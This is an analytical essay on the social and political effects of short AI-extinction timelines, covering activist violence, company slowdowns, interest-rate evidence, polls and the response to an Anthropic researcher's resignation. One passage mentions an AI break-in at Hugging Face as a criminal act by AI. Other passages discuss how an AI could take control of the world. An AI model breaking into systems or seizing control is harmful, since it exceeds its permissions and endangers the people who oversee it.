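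Moreno-Gama's document linked the alleged attack to extinction, which makes Weiss-Blatt's account plausible. But the case is harder to generalise from because his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). People in psychosis often build their fears around whatever they have been reading, so without the AI warnings he might have fixed on another subject. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, found that violent threats against AI companies were rising. But people can also threaten an AI company because they have lost a job or oppose a data centre, so that trend doesn't measure the effect of believing in extinction.

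PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Kirchner's case supports only part of this argument. He belonged to a group committed to nonviolence, and his colleagues had urged him to calm down, but the crisis still happened. His membership did mean that people who knew him noticed the danger and called the police. Moreno-Gama had only posted in public forums, where moderators could warn him or threaten a ban but had no way of knowing what he was doing in Texas.

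### What companies and their employees have done

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not stop work themselves. Signing an open letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, though criticising an employer's plans in public carries some risk. The number of signatures shows that the concern extends well beyond a few dissidents, but not what employees who didn't sign believe or how soon each signatory expects superintelligence.

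On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

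In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The small effect is not surprising, because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and other companies have not stopped training. The estimate depends on the project's model, but even if the true figure is ten times higher, the delay would postpone these capabilities by less than five weeks.

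A delay can still help if the company uses it well. Amodei wanted better security and alignment for a particular model, and six weeks of work might achieve that even if it barely postpones dangerous AI. The announcement also shows that a leading company can postpone a large training run without an accident or a government order forcing it to. A year's delay would be a much harder test, because competitors might overtake the company.

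### What urgency does to plans

Ellsberg remembered his fear of nuclear war as "an enlivening burden". He and his colleagues at RAND believed they were literally working to save the world, and he compared them to members of a religious order. Henry's donations and Blair's move to the Center for AI Safety suggest that short timelines can concentrate effort in the same way. Nobody has followed a group of such people long enough to find out how many keep up the pace. Kirchner is an extreme example of what can go wrong. A more common one may be a researcher who burns out in the third year after working without holidays because the end seemed two years away.

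Urgency can also persuade people that they must build the dangerous technology themselves. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be among those at the frontier. To use invented numbers, suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it builds superintelligence first and 30% if a rival does. It then has a reason to race. But if the rival reasons the same way, both take fewer precautions, and the risk might rise to 40% whoever wins. A short timeline makes racing more tempting because treaties and regulation seem too slow. The supposed Soviet lead in missiles similarly helped to justify a large American build-up.

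In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to make the nearness of AGI a reason to cooperate. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. On some of the November 2026 forecasts, a leading company could already meet that condition. But OpenAI would have to agree with the forecast and judge its rival careful enough, when OpenAI had the most to lose by giving up.

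Mowshowitz advises making plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027. Past measurements are noisy, he argues, and a small error in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can change the predicted date a lot. He worries that some people have overreacted to the METR report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as their main scenario. AI companies or governments might also slow development, which would make a plan built for a single year obsolete even if the original forecast was sound.

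An invented example shows when this advice pays. The table gives each plan's chance of preventing a catastrophe.

| Plan | If the crucial events come in 2027 | If they come later | Overall, with a 40% chance of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on an emergency pause | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| Only slow research and training | 5% | 50% | 32% |
| Some of both | 30% | 40% | 36% |

With these numbers, the mixed plan is best if the chance of 2027 is between about 29% and 75%. Someone nearly certain of the date would do better to ignore Mowshowitz's advice and put everything into the plan for that date. His own estimate for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, somewhat under 50%, is well inside the range that favors the mixed plan.

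The advice to have a mixed plan applies better to a movement than to each person in it. If one campaigner works only on an emergency pause while another trains researchers who will be useful in 2035, the two together have a mixed plan. Jurkovic's advice to switch to lobbying for a pause is therefore riskier if most of the movement follows it than if one person does, because everyone's work would then depend on the same date.

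*Biblical advice for people with short AI timelines*, a 2021 blog post, finds similar advice in the New Testament. Some early Christians gave up work, and the second letter to the Thessalonians tells them to earn their own living. The blogger concludes that people with short timelines should keep their jobs, respect ordinary morality and probably have a pension. The letter corrects people who thought the day of the Lord had already come, but it doesn't say that the idle Christians had stopped working because they expected the end. The advice was practical whatever their reason, because those who followed it lost little if the end was near and avoided poverty if it wasn't. Miller's followers had no such protection after leaving their crops in the ground.

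### Whether believers act as if they believed

Some critics suspect that people who warn of extinction do not believe their own warnings, because they behave too normally. Wennerberg accepts that AI safety researchers are sincere and asks why they have so much trouble convincing anyone else. He thinks Hubinger wrote about the death of all humans as if it were "a fun little factoid", and that Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project obscure the danger with careful qualifications. Wennerberg says that if he expected the end that soon, he would be at risk of going mad and "wouldn't be making pretty charts about it". He finds the Stop AI activists easier to believe. Some of them lived in homeless shelters to devote themselves to the cause.

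Calm is weak evidence of disbelief, though. Surgeons and bomb disposal teams learn to stay calm because panic makes them worse at their jobs, and Wennerberg himself suggests that the researchers have trained themselves to do the same. Ellsberg wrote sober analyses of nuclear war while refusing a pension he did not expect to collect. Shlegeris's caveats also keep his forecast from reading as a flat prediction of extinction.

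What people give up is better evidence of their beliefs than their tone is. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Hubinger's choice of job is weak evidence of his beliefs. He may think he can do the most good by working on alignment where the most capable models are, but someone who cared only about the job's high pay and interesting work would make the same choice.

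Demanding drastic action as proof of belief is also dangerous. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example" to show that he was "fully sincere". A person who thinks there is a 10% risk of extinction should ask what would lower it, and violence would probably raise it by discrediting the people who want AI development to slow down.

Wennerberg has another explanation, that the researchers secretly enjoy the drama. He points out that the AI 2027 team call a world that never builds superintelligence unrealistic and prefer one that builds it safely by 2040, after a last party with champagne. But people who think an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty would naturally want one, provided it was safe. People can also enjoy an idea they believe, as the Millerites' longing for Christ's return showed.

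### What interest rates can show

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied reasoning like that of the experiment with Camping's followers to the whole economy. Their essay *AGI and the EMH* argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors widely expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to soon be much richer or dead have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money.

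A standard formula shows the size of the effect:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. The factor *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If *θ* is 1, expected growth of 30% a year instead of 2% raises the rate by 28 percentage points. A 10% chance of extinction within a year adds about 10 points. When the essay appeared, 30-year US government bonds paid less than 2% above inflation, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

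The argument applies whether people expect AI to go well or badly, so it avoids the difficulty with empty retirement accounts. Like the Camping experiment, however, it would not detect moderate fears. Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10% over a decade, is about 1% a year, so rates would rise by only about one percentage point even if every investor agreed with him. Ten-year real rates in the United States rose by more than three points between the end of 2021 and late 2023, mostly because the central bank was fighting inflation.

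Low rates are also weak evidence about whether the people giving the warnings are sincere, because those people own a tiny share of the world's savings. If people with 1% of all savings demanded an extra 10 percentage points of interest, the average rate would rise by only about 0.1 points. Chow and his colleagues answer that believers could profit by betting that rates will rise, which would push rates towards the right level. But such a bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. Most people also can't borrow large sums for 30 years without a house or something similar as security.

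Some people may even respond to short timelines by saving more. One reply to Annapurna argued that people have a reason to build up savings now if they fear joining a "permanent underclass" who own nothing when AI takes over their work. If enough investors did so, their saving would push rates down and hide some of the effect that the formula predicts.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, although expectations of explosive growth or extinction should have raised them. The study covered few releases, all well before METR's report on Anthropic. Still, the result suggests that investors in those years did not treat better models as a sign that radical change was near. They may have been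 wrong, as the same markets were when they priced American mortgages as safe until 2007.

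## How critics and the public respond to urgent warnings

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a major advance, and White House officials said that warnings of imminent AGI had been wrong. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that AI could kill everyone within a few years. The post drew far more attention than earlier resignations had. Critics responded very differently in the two episodes.

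### The reaction to GPT-5

Sam Altman apologised for the poor launch of GPT-5, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reprints Sacks's argument. Sacks wrote that the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics.

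Sacks did not deny that AI was improving. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he called the situation "Goldilocks", with five American companies competing hard, and added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote, without any such caveat, that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

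Sacks described the market accurately, but his observations hardly tested the forecasts he rejected. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes over most AI research during 2027, so both people who believed the scenario and people who thought it absurd could have expected several companies to be level in August 2025. A disappointing model was far from proof that Kokotajlo was wrong, but it was a reason to expect AGI somewhat later, and he moved his median back that month, to the end of 2029.

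The disappointment was also partly due to the name GPT-5, which Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argues OpenAI should have saved for one of the larger models it was planning. Progress had not slowed when measured by METR's time horizons, but the newsletter predicted that policymakers would believe it had, and that preparing for transformative AI would come to seem less urgent.

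In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked some of the people Sacks was criticising to respond. The AI researcher David Krueger thought people had overreacted to GPT-5 but agreed there had been hype, some of it from company executives who had promised AI workers by the end of the year. Russell repeated his point that a danger can be distant and still need work now. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was worried about the forecasters on her own side. If AGI did not arrive in 2027, she expected people to say that those who had predicted it had made fools of themselves and that no one should ever listen to them again. She thought this would be unfair to anyone who had given 2027 only a 20% chance. She also feared it would hurt people who worried about AI safety but had never given a short timeline.

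By the following spring, public interest seemed to have faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), the introduction to an interview with Soares, recalls the open letters and draft laws of a few years earlier and says people then "moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's parties.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, announced on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that their own staff "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is out.

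Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. X counts a new view each time the same person sees a post, and many of the people who saw Coxon's thread must have disagreed with it. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he writes of "over 100 million accounts" showing that the public is ready for the subject. But the gap between Coxon's thread and the earlier posts is too large for repeat views to explain much of it.

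Many of Coxon's colleagues said he was right. Hubinger added his own estimate, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects more of the replies. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

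These replies support Coxon's description of his colleagues better than they support his date. Turner and Wang gave no date, Wolfe gave no probability, and Hubinger spoke of a decade, which runs about six years past the end of 2030. Samuel Marks, who spoke of the next few years, came closest to Coxon's date. The replies also can't show how common the belief is, since employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to say so in public.

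Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. A few days later Senator Chris Van Hollen said "We need to pump the brakes", as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports. President Trump continued to play down the danger. Sanders had been working on legislation before Coxon resigned, and the warning gave his campaign a larger audience.

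### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. Several pollsters found that opinion moved from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. By September, 77% of Americans in one survey were worried about rising electricity prices. By contrast, when Hinton left Google in 2023, most people had only just discovered chatbots, and he had no existing anger to draw on.

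This fits the failure of the earlier resignations, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from more than a thousand AI company employees, was published in July 2026, well after opinion had turned. Some of them were much more senior than Coxon, yet the letter had far less effect. It asked for government support, whereas Coxon accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that everyone could be dead by the end of the decade.

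The near date may therefore have helped his warning spread, but this is conjecture. Unlike the letter, Coxon's post also had a single author, who had quit his job and was willing to go on television. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, credits his confident tone and Hubinger's quick agreement. She also points to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which had given people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

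Lichtenberg also considers that Coxon was partly lucky. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others, who do the same. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether a cascade starts. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so Coxon's 100 million views don't make him more likely to be right than Sharma, who had 1 million.

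Lichtenberg's other explanation is weaker. He thinks AI extinction is now within the "Overton window", the range of positions politicians can safely take at a given time. His evidence is that Sanders and Cruz are talking about the subject. But that is what he is trying to explain, so it can't also be his evidence.

### Polls before and after

Majorities of Americans were telling pollsters that they feared AI long before news reports in September gave the impression that the public had suddenly become afraid. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) dates from the year of the Center for AI Safety's statement. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News poll from October 2025, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll that the magazine The Argument ran three months before Coxon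 resigned. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll from the week after the resignation, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives its detailed results. Quinnipiac University published its own poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), at the end of September.

| Poll of Americans | Date | Result |
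|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | 61% believe AI could threaten civilisation |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 53% think it likely that AI will destroy humanity |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 27% of voters think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

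The choice of sample and wording can affect poll results as much as events between polls. The Yahoo and Argument polls both came before Coxon and used nearly the same question, but their results differ by 26 percentage points. Comparing only The Argument's poll with Politico's, which would suggest that fear more than doubled in three months, could therefore be misleading. Politico's 63% also includes the 26% of respondents who called the risk only "moderate". The other 37% saw a significant risk or thought the outcome almost certain.

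Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the resignation, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% said more harm, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), up 11 points from the previous April. In September, after three weeks of coverage of Coxon, the figure was 53%. The 11-point rise therefore came before his warning. Fear of extinction could still have grown after it, because people can come to fear extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life.

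Over a longer period, concern has risen mostly among liberals. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Who gives the warnings may partly explain the difference. In message tests before Coxon's resignation, Engagious (2026) told Americans they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The people tested supported all six proposed AI policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to gain support for regulation.

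Few people who expect extinction treat it as a political priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. About 93% of those who thought AI extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI. Jain's title says they "don't care", but some may expect extinction to be far off. Someone who thinks AI will probably end humanity in 300 years can reasonably put the price of food first. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people when they expect extinction.

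Public preferences depend a good deal on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which 47% chose, and only 30% wanted to stop until developers' systems could be evaluated for safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

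### The objection that 2030 is implausible

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims made for language models, told readers two days after Coxon's resignation that AI would not kill everyone by 2030. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or any time soon, and points out that they are not yet superintelligent. Even if both were true, he writes, somebody would still have to explain how this would lead to everyone's death. He has never seen a convincing account, and considers the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt so far, but weak. He also thinks people who warn of extinction know very little about how wars are fought.

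Only part of this concerns the date. Marcus accepts that superintelligence will presumably exist eventually, and his demand for a mechanism would be just as reasonable if Coxon had said 2090. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chess novice can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves. This is a fair reason to expect people to lose a contest with something much more intelligent, but a weaker reason to expect human extinction, because an AI could take control of the world without killing everyone.

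Marcus concedes more than his headline suggests. He defends Coxon against people who lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative. He believes that many insiders sincerely fear extinction, and agrees with Coxon that the companies are guilty of hubris. It terrifies him that people who think their work could be so dangerous have found reasons to continue it. He also praises *If Anyone Builds It* as a call to take the risks of AI seriously.

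### The claim that the warnings are marketing

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. According to Axios, many people decided that the post was either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

The accusation comes in several versions, which need different evidence. Jones, writing for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, thinks companies deliberately exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. He also suspects a commercial motive behind their calls for regulation, since new rules could raise costs for smaller rivals. Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was "a marketing stunt", saying that executives usually choose milder words for the press than they use in private. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether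 he would still do so once the sale had made them valuable, which is a reasonable question, since he gave up nothing by making the offer.

The content of the warnings is better evidence than the denials about whether they were marketing. A company that wanted to impress investors might say its product was powerful enough to be dangerous, but it would be less likely to want its head of alignment science to add that it had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. Coxon said publicly that his former employer was behaving irresponsibly. Deliberate marketing is therefore an unlikely explanation for these two posts, but it could still explain what some executives have said about the risk.

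In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has taught the public to see AI as the creation of geniuses whom nobody else is qualified to question, so journalists repeat its estimates of the risk without asking where the numbers come from. He thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe this story themselves. If so, Jones's accusation of deliberate exaggeration does not apply to them. Ball would rather challenge this framing of AI than argue about whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

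Ball is right that skill at training models does not make someone an expert on extinction, and Marcus says much the same. But the industry did not invent the story. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Ball himself mentions, came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Criticising the framing may explain why people accept a 10% estimate too readily, but it can't show whether the estimate is too high.

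Marcus's version does not depend on anyone's motives. He thinks a decade of sincere warnings has made the companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" every time someone says AI will kill everyone. But investors also look at a company's revenue and products, and Marcus offers no way to tell how much of the money the warnings brought in. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios reported that Anthropic's share sale could value the company at $2 trillion, but the valuation might have been just as high if Coxon had left quietly.

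Most Americans don't see the warnings as advertising. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders believed what they said about the danger, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Present harms and missing instructions

Marcus and Jones both think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Jones cites copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. He still calls the threat from AI "very real" and includes in it rogue systems that build bioweapons or attack infrastructure, so he objects more to the exaggeration than to the idea of danger.

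Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in experiments where people read extinction headlines, and there was little sign of it in the autumn of 2026 either. If Lichtenberg is right, anger about data centres and electricity bills came before Coxon's warning and helped it spread. Weeks after the warning, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents. None of this evidence measures how newspaper space or Senate time was used, and a Senate briefing on extinction could well replace one on bias.

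Because of this competition for attention, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk to the public about jobs and children. If that works, concern about present harms could help bring about rules that also reduce the risk of extinction.

Forlini complains that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. A friend who covers the arts asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and she found no answer in Coxon's posts. He had not named a project to shut down, a law to pass or an executive who should resign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he had given no specific examples of the negligence he alleged.

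Forlini and Lorenz want different things, and Lorenz has the stronger case. A person doesn't need to know how to prevent a danger before warning about it, and within a week other people had proposed a ban, a treaty and a coordinated slowdown. But Coxon also accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, and readers could fairly expect him to say what they had done. He may have had legal reasons for leaving this out, since technology companies often make staff sign confidentiality agreements.

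### What a near date does to the argument

The reaction to GPT-5 is the clearest case of critics using a date against those who gave it. Sacks and Krishnan argued that superintelligence was not about to arrive, not that it would be safe, and Krishnan went on to call the whole idea harmful. When a dispute is about timing, a single disappointing product can seem to settle it, even though the product gives no evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence built in 2035. Toner feared the same thing would happen on a larger scale if 2027 passed uneventfully.

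The critics of 2026 faced a nearer and more frightening date but mostly argued about other things. Marcus put 2030 in his headline but spent much of his article on the missing mechanism. Ball set the numbers aside, and Forlini and Lorenz asked for evidence and instructions. Jones came closest to attacking the timing when he accused technology leaders of crying wolf. One likely reason for the difference is that Sacks could point to an event, whereas Coxon's deadline was more than four years away. A date may be most useful to critics once it passes or something happens that makes it look wrong.

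A near date could also make people who warn about AI look like a doomsday cult. According to Marcus, the *New York Times* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* dismissed the book as being like Scientology, even though the book gives no date. Certainty that everyone will die may be enough to invite the comparison. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding a year makes such comparisons more common.
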